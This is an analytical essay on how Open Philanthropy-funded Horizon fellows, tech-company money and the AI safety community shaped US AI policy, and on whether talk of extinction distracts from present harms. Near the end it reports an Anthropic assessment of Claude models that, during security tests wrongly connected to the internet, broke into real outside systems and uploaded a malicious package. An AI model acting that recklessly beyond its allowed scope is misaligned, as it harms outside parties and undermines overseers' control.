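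Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the fellowships created a conflict of interest because their funder had ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy's senior AI policy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, called the idea of a financial motive "misguided".

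The licensing debate partly supports Levine, because AI companies disagreed about licences and so the network had no single industry position to serve. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to require licences, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences would entrench the biggest companies, which could best afford to comply. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden those same companies and spare smaller ones. Raji and Levine could both be right at different times, since a rule that applies only above a certain size burdens the leaders most at first and later protects them from companies trying to catch up.

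Horizon's main defence is that its fellows think for themselves. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, does not direct them to particular offices, and refuses money from donors who want specific policies. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also promised ideological diversity and required no particular worldview. The people most likely to apply to a programme advertised in those terms already care about such risks, so the programme has little need to screen for them.

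Still, the Examiner reported that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation. Zwetsloot's examples of fellows' projects included checking AI tools for equity, a standard subject of AI ethics.

*Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that Bordelon had implied the movement was "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". One commenter still thought there was something to discuss and, citing the activist Holly Elmore, wrote that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for an AI pause because they might lose influence. If that is true, wanting access made the funders more cautious about what they asked for.

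### Company money and the shortage of experts

Both Horizon and its critics told Politico that Washington had too few people who understood technology. In a second report, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, Bordelon (2023) traced part of the problem to 1995, when Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment. Travis Moore, a former Capitol Hill aide, recalled having to ask a big technology company to explain a cybersecurity bill because nobody in Congress could. The shortage has lasted. In October 2026, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that apparently no House member directly employed anyone to work only on AI.

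Technology companies also helped pay for AI fellows in the Senate. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for 50 years, added six AI fellows in Senate offices. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was still advising Microsoft and OpenAI, suggested the idea over dinner in July and asked friends at the companies for money. The fellows were at work by October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the funding, and Horizon added $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took an AAAS fellow too.

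AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and Open Philanthropy said almost exactly the same about Horizon. Stretton objected to both programmes. That is the consistent position, since a company selling AI has a more direct financial interest in the rules than a foundation worried about catastrophe.

The companies also lobby on a much larger scale. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is more than twice what Horizon received in three years, though it covers every issue the companies care about, from tax to privacy. Their spending makes it less plausible that one network is taking over Washington. Horizon's donors still deserve scrutiny, and a fellow inside an office can learn and do things that an outside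 lobbyist cannot.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, raised a different objection, that fellows leave after a year or two and take their knowledge with them. Horizon seems to do better than most on this. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile for donors, reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This is good news for a legislature short of experts, but anyone suspicious of Horizon's donors may worry that their influence could outlast the grants.

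### How the AI safety community found recruits

Many applicants for these jobs had probably come across the ideas years earlier. Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, began studying the AI safety community in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding it heavily. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, lists Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang as Ahmed's collaborators. First Monday published the resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in 2024.

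Ahmed and colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. To find out how it sustains itself, they looked at four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who gets friends, reading and a career plan from this community. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models.

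Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruitment and research reinforce each other in this way. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund strengthened the process in 2022 by paying for organisations, research and media. The fund collapsed along with his exchange, FTX, but the community kept growing.

On Hendrix's podcast, Ahmed added that some computer science professors had used the fund's money to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and considered it an ordinary grant. A listener at one of Ahmed's talks had asked whether the field had a custom of disclosing its funders, as people now expect of tobacco-funded research. Ahmed said the field had "a hard opposite" and cited the forum posts about playing down such links.

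The study describes how a community works and explains well why its members might arrive in Washington with similar assumptions. But most academic fields also have mentors, conferences and prizes, so the pattern alone doesn't suggest anything improper. The authors chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they cannot say whether AI ethics is any less insular. Some people closer to AI safety accept part of the criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual community outside universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

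### From access to policy

Politico's end-of-year article, reposted as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described a "small army" of effective altruists that was "dominating" how Washington approached AI. Staff lists can establish that the fellows had access, but showing that they dominated policy would require evidence of decisions that came out differently because of them.

Licensing was the clearest request. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom Bordelon calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing plan to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. Alstott said about 40 congressional staffers from both parties had seen it, and asked the recipients not to post it on the public internet. RAND said the plan was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about AI's existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony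 had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress did not pass a licensing law.

RAND's part in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the best evidence of an effect on policy. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order*, a summary of a later Politico report, RAND advised extensively on the order and helped to draft the final documents. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week. He had reason to exaggerate to his staff, but his account is consistent with DailyAI's.

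The money's effect is harder to judge. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* notes that Matheny and Alstott worked together in the Biden White House before joining RAND in 2022. Their former colleagues would probably have listened to them without a grant. But Open Philanthropy had paid to launch CSET, which Matheny led before entering the White House, so its money may have helped earlier.

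The content of the order suggests that RAND was one influence among several. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, which is much less than requiring a licence. In *Contesting AI Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press, Wang (2024) observed that the order's idea of safety ranged from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. Wang attributes this breadth to the word "safety", which lets groups with different aims cooperate without agreeing on a definition. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any influence RAND had on it was short-lived.

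Export controls are a more lasting policy, and suspicion about Open Philanthropy's influence on them is strongest on the left. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the White House to push hawkish China policy. The Examiner found two Horizon fellows whose official profiles mention work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. National security hawks had their own reasons to want such controls, so the fellows may have helped with work their hosts would have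 done anyway.

Frazier (2024), a law professor, addressed the AI safety community's influence more directly than any other Tech Policy Press contributor and thought it had achieved rather little. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* said that the 2023 letter calling for a moratorium had done nothing to slow AI down, and that regulation had not much changed AI companies' long-term ambitions. Frazier saw the months ahead as a test of whether the community could win popular support.

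More than two years later, the community has still won little legislation. In September 2026, House members from both parties were still asking their leaders to advance AI guardrails (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). They cited recent "warning shots", which probably did more than any fellowship to make the subject urgent. The Trump administration now attacks effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026).

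In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026), who works in AI safety, lists half a dozen pending AI bills and says many colleagues in the San Francisco area treat Washington as beyond their control. The post also describes draft conditions for government-licensed AI evaluators that might exclude METR and Apollo, two of the AI safety community's own testing groups. A network that controlled the drafting would probably not have proposed one of these conditions, which would bar evaluators from taking money from funders with ties to AI companies.

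### Foundations that fund AI ethics

The same test applies to foundations on the other side. Moore's experience with the cybersecurity bill led to TechCongress, which had sent nearly 100 technology fellows to Congress by late 2023. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman funded its launch, but TechCongress later stopped taking corporate money and turned to philanthropies such as Knight and Ford, which also support Tech Policy Press. In late 2023, its fellows were working on AI policy for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces 15 more fellows for 2026.

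Horizon's fellows had much the same access. But TechCongress looks for people with a general interest in technology policy and treats an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a warning sign, so its donors have less chance of promoting a single cause. Horizon also funds TechCongress, with $240,000 recorded in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a grants database.

Critics from AI ethics have had direct access too. Raji attended the Senate's AI forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University, who told Politico that Open Philanthropy was "planting various people in various places", had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before. The blueprint was not binding, but writing a White House document puts someone at least as close to power as advising on one. Bordelon's reports don't connect that work to a foundation grant, and it would be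 unfair to assume a connection because Ford or Knight pays for related research. Open Philanthropy's critics should likewise have evidence connecting a policy to its grants before they attribute the policy to them.

Raji told Politico that the effective altruists had far more money and organisation than the civil rights groups. She may well be right, since $330 million is a great deal for one funder to spend on a single set of risks. But neither Bordelon nor Matsakis gives a comparable total for the foundations that support AI ethics, so the size of the gap is unknown.

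## Did talk of AGI and extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of AI safety often say that it takes attention as well as money away from other work. This distraction argument holds that because journalists, researchers and legislators have limited time, spending it on AGI or extinction leaves less for discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. This is a causal claim, so evidence can support or weaken it.

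### Salvaggio's six traps

In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (March 2025), Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who was then a fellow at Tech Policy Press, urged policymakers to be sceptical of companies that promise AGI. The essay criticises the AI industry and the politicians who believe it, and does not mention effective altruism or extinction. Its criticism applies to AI safety researchers only to the extent that they also treat AGI as the most important goal.

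The essay builds on a paper by 16 authors, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. Salvaggio was one of them, and so was Jacob Metcalf. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals for AI research. Salvaggio explains them as follows, while warning that the co-authors may not agree with every detail:

- Illusion of consensus: people talk as if they agree on what AGI is. Anthropic's Dario Amodei means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman means one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.
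- Supercharging bad science: researchers under pressure to show progress confuse a product that works with a theory that is true. A bridge can bear weight without understanding gravity.
- Presuming value-neutrality: a purely technical goal hides political choices, such as whether a machine should distribute resources on our behalf.
- Goal lottery: researchers pursue a goal because money or data happens to be available. Much AI research uses consumer and social media data because there is plenty of it.
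- Generality debt: people postpone hard decisions in the hope that AGI will make them. Some accept rising energy use now because they expect AGI to solve climate change.
- Normalised exclusion: most people have no say in the field's goals. Labour unions have had little input, although AGI's promoters expect it to transform work.

Salvaggio's remedies are specificity about what a system is for, pluralism about which goals are worth pursuing, and inclusion of the people AI affects. Specificity is the easiest to put into practice, because a legislator can ask a company which task its system performs and how well. It works better for a tool that reads X-rays than for a chatbot, which customers use in ways the developer never planned.

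### What the survey asked

The essay's main evidence is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Because the question was about a method rather than a date, a researcher could doubt that bigger versions of today's systems will be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea within five years. The survey therefore doesn't fully support the essay's headline.

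AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students. Of the respondents, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research. According to the AI news site The Decoder, 53% were from North America. Academics have less reason than company staff to exaggerate progress, but they know less about models that companies have not released.

The two camps also share doubts about scaling. TechSpot quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticising "the vast investments in scaling". Russell is one of the best-known scientists to warn that AI could escape human control. Salvaggio also cites the finding that 77% of respondents would rather design AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. Most AI safety researchers would probably have given the same answer.

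### The strongest version of the argument

Salvaggio says that AGI "distracts from better-defined goals", which is about as close as the outlet's essays come to the distraction argument. In a 2023 essay, Brian Chen argued instead that the language of safety would absorb the demands of civil rights advocates.

A stronger version of this argument comes from AlgorithmWatch in Germany. Loi and colleagues accept that long-term risks matter and that research on present and future harms could, in theory, inform each other. They object to longtermist calculations in which huge future populations outweigh people alive now. In their view, human rights violations count for less in these calculations because they affect fewer people and because the calculations add up benefits without recognising rights that nobody may trade away. They conclude that "one framework is designed to override the other".

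Loi and colleagues add that this way of thinking suits AI companies. Profits continue if AI remains under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone, whereas a company that has to answer for a discriminatory product may lose money this year. They also suspect that longtermists overlook slow disasters. For example, human rights abuses could weaken democracies, which might then fail to cooperate against a threat to everyone's survival. The researchers admit that only empirical research could establish how common this bias is.

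The point about arithmetic is good against strict longtermists, but few legislators hold that view. Legislators respond to voters, donors and headlines. The point about profits is weaker, because Meta's Yann LeCun attacked SB 1047, which suggests that rules against catastrophic risks can threaten a company's plans.

### The Senate roadmap

The US Senate is a good place to look for distraction because senators have limited time. In autumn 2023, Chuck Schumer and three colleagues held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" with more than 150 experts. They published their conclusions in a 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) summarised it for Tech Policy Press that day.

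Civil rights groups were unhappy with the report, and Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected their reactions the next day in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. The law professor Spencer Overton counted three uses of the word "bias" in the report, two of them in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that tenant-screening systems wrongly attach criminal or eviction records to people with similar names, and that the senators had only acknowledged that "some have concerns" about such effects. *Making Civil Rights a Priority in US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024) also interviewed two civil rights advocates within hours of the report's release.

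On 20 May a coalition answered with a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), published by Friends of the Earth and a dozen other groups. EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation that helped write it, counted 53 organisations and advocates behind it. The coalition listed 206 resources on eleven subjects, from racial justice and immigration to competition and climate change. It calculated that 41% of forum participants were affiliated with the technology industry, and credited Tech Policy Press's tracker for much of what the public knew about the closed meetings.

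Four of the shadow report's authors discussed it on the Tech Policy Press podcast on 26 May. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), Paramita Shah of Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, said the debate had been "stuck in a conversation about existential threats" when Congress could have been holding hearings on what the government buys and who oversees it.

Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab gave an example of what such hearings might cover. Conti-Cook had represented a man in prison who, with other prisoners, noticed that one vague question seemed to decide whether a risk-assessment tool recommended them for release. They asked for the manual that told counsellors how to answer it, and the prison refused, saying it was a trade secret. They eventually got the manual, which did not make the question much clearer.

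But Conti-Cook and the other guests mostly blamed industry. Conti-Cook said that companies had secured "a great deal of delay". Sarah West of the AI Now Institute complained that companies had dominated the forums, and Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change, a racial justice group, added that rivalry with China was overshadowing civil rights.

The text of the roadmap supports them more than it supports Shah. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in its introduction, then made these recommendations among many others:

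| Subject | What the senators recommended |
| --- | --- |
| Innovation | Spend at least $32 billion a year, outside defence, as soon as possible |
| Civil rights | Apply existing laws to AI, look for gaps, and regulate high-risk uses case by case if necessary |
| Privacy | Support a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law |
| Powerful models | Work out when to require testing before release |
| AGI | Define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, then develop a policy |
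| Bioweapons | Consider the advice of two national commissions |

Only innovation got a large sum of money. For both civil rights and catastrophic risk, the senators recommended that committees study or consider action, though they went further on privacy. Four of the nine forums covered standard subjects of AI ethics: the workforce, high-impact uses of AI, elections and democracy, and privacy and liability. Only one was about safeguarding against AI risks in general.

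People who worry about AGI did get something from the process. Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed the senators' recognition of risks from AGI, though with a reservation. In the blog post *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, thezvi described the roadmap's attitude to benefits and risks as "why not both?" Matt Mittelsteadt of the free-market Mercatus Center complained to Tech Policy Press about provisions for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". But if extinction had dominated the Senate's agenda, the roadmap would probably have contained firmer rules to prevent it, especially as Schumer's three colleagues had all hosted Horizon fellows.

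West made a subtler and stronger objection, that the senators wrote about AI as a speculative technology whose effects nobody yet knew, which gave them an excuse to wait. Fear of AGI can encourage that attitude, but so can excitement about it, and the $32 billion suggests that excitement had more influence here.

### Looking for a trade-off

The most careful reply to the distraction argument came from a group made up mostly of philosophers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument formally to test each step. In this version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that does not exist yet. The conclusion is that talk with these effects must distract from present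 harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for any of the steps. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Technology executives were already powerful, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

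They judged the distraction claim "largely unsupported", while accepting that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want companies to clean up their training data, while someone worried about an AI takeover may think this would achieve nothing. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. His affiliation is a reason to check the argument carefully, but most of it is sound. Its weak point is its use of Newsom's bills, which show that politicians can act on present harms while others talk about extinction, but not whether they might have done more without that talk.

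For direct evidence, Swoboda and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of five things: AI policy, Google searches, AI ethicists' Twitter followers, grants, and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side. It covers 2023, when extinction first made headlines, and most of its results count against the distraction argument:

- President Biden's executive order covered present harms as well as the most powerful models.
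- Searches for most of the AI ethicists and organisations in the sample held steady or rose after that spring. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on most of them.
- Prominent AI ethicists gained Twitter followers faster than before.
- In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. That November, ten foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

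The Bletchley summit is the main evidence that talk of AGI and extinction drew attention away from present harms. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work. The comparison with environmentalism doesn't help much, because nobody has established whether concern about climate change drew attention away from older problems such as air pollution.

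A bigger difficulty is that ChatGPT made almost everything about AI more popular in 2023. AI ethics could have gained searches, followers and grants while its share of the total shrank, and these figures don't measure that share. Grants also take months to arrange, so some of the 2023 awards may reflect decisions that foundations made before extinction was in the news. The figures make a large absolute loss for AI ethics unlikely, but a smaller effect, or one that appeared after 2023, remains possible.

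### Progress and break-ins since the essay

AI has advanced considerably since Salvaggio's essay. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

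Policymakers would have done better to listen to the companies about the pace of progress than to discount what they said. Adam Becker's certainty that AGI is not coming looks harder to defend. The AAAI respondents may still be right about scaling, because companies have made their models bigger and also changed how they train them.

Generality debt is the trap that depends most on AGI being distant. Putting off a decision until a technology arrives is reckless if the technology may never come, and less so if it is close. Even if it is close, waiting still causes emissions, and somebody still has to decide who benefits. The warning about bad science also depends partly on AGI being distant. Mathematics problems have right answers, so a score of 94% is hard to dismiss as marketing, though it doesn't prove that a system is generally intelligent.

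The other four traps apply even if AGI is near. A law about AGI has to define the term however soon AGI arrives, as the senators recognised. Money and convenient data will influence research goals either way. The points about values and exclusion become more urgent if AGI is near, since unions have most reason to demand a say when machines are about to do much of their members' work.

Recent accidents have also made present harms harder to separate from future risks. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models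 had discounted signs that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Such behaviour was once a standard example of a speculative risk, and it has now affected real systems. The four break-ins were far less serious than extinction, and an AI ethicist could reasonably describe them as a familiar kind of corporate failure, in which a company made a mistake and outsiders bore the risk. Shah's questions about oversight and accountability apply to them as much as to immigration software.

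Tech Policy Press devoted a 45-minute podcast episode to the possible effects of another 2026 hack, involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other recent episodes covered civil rights in the age of AI and where AI fails LGBTQ people. The podcast covered both kinds of harm, though its schedule is only a small piece of evidence about whether one distracted from the other.
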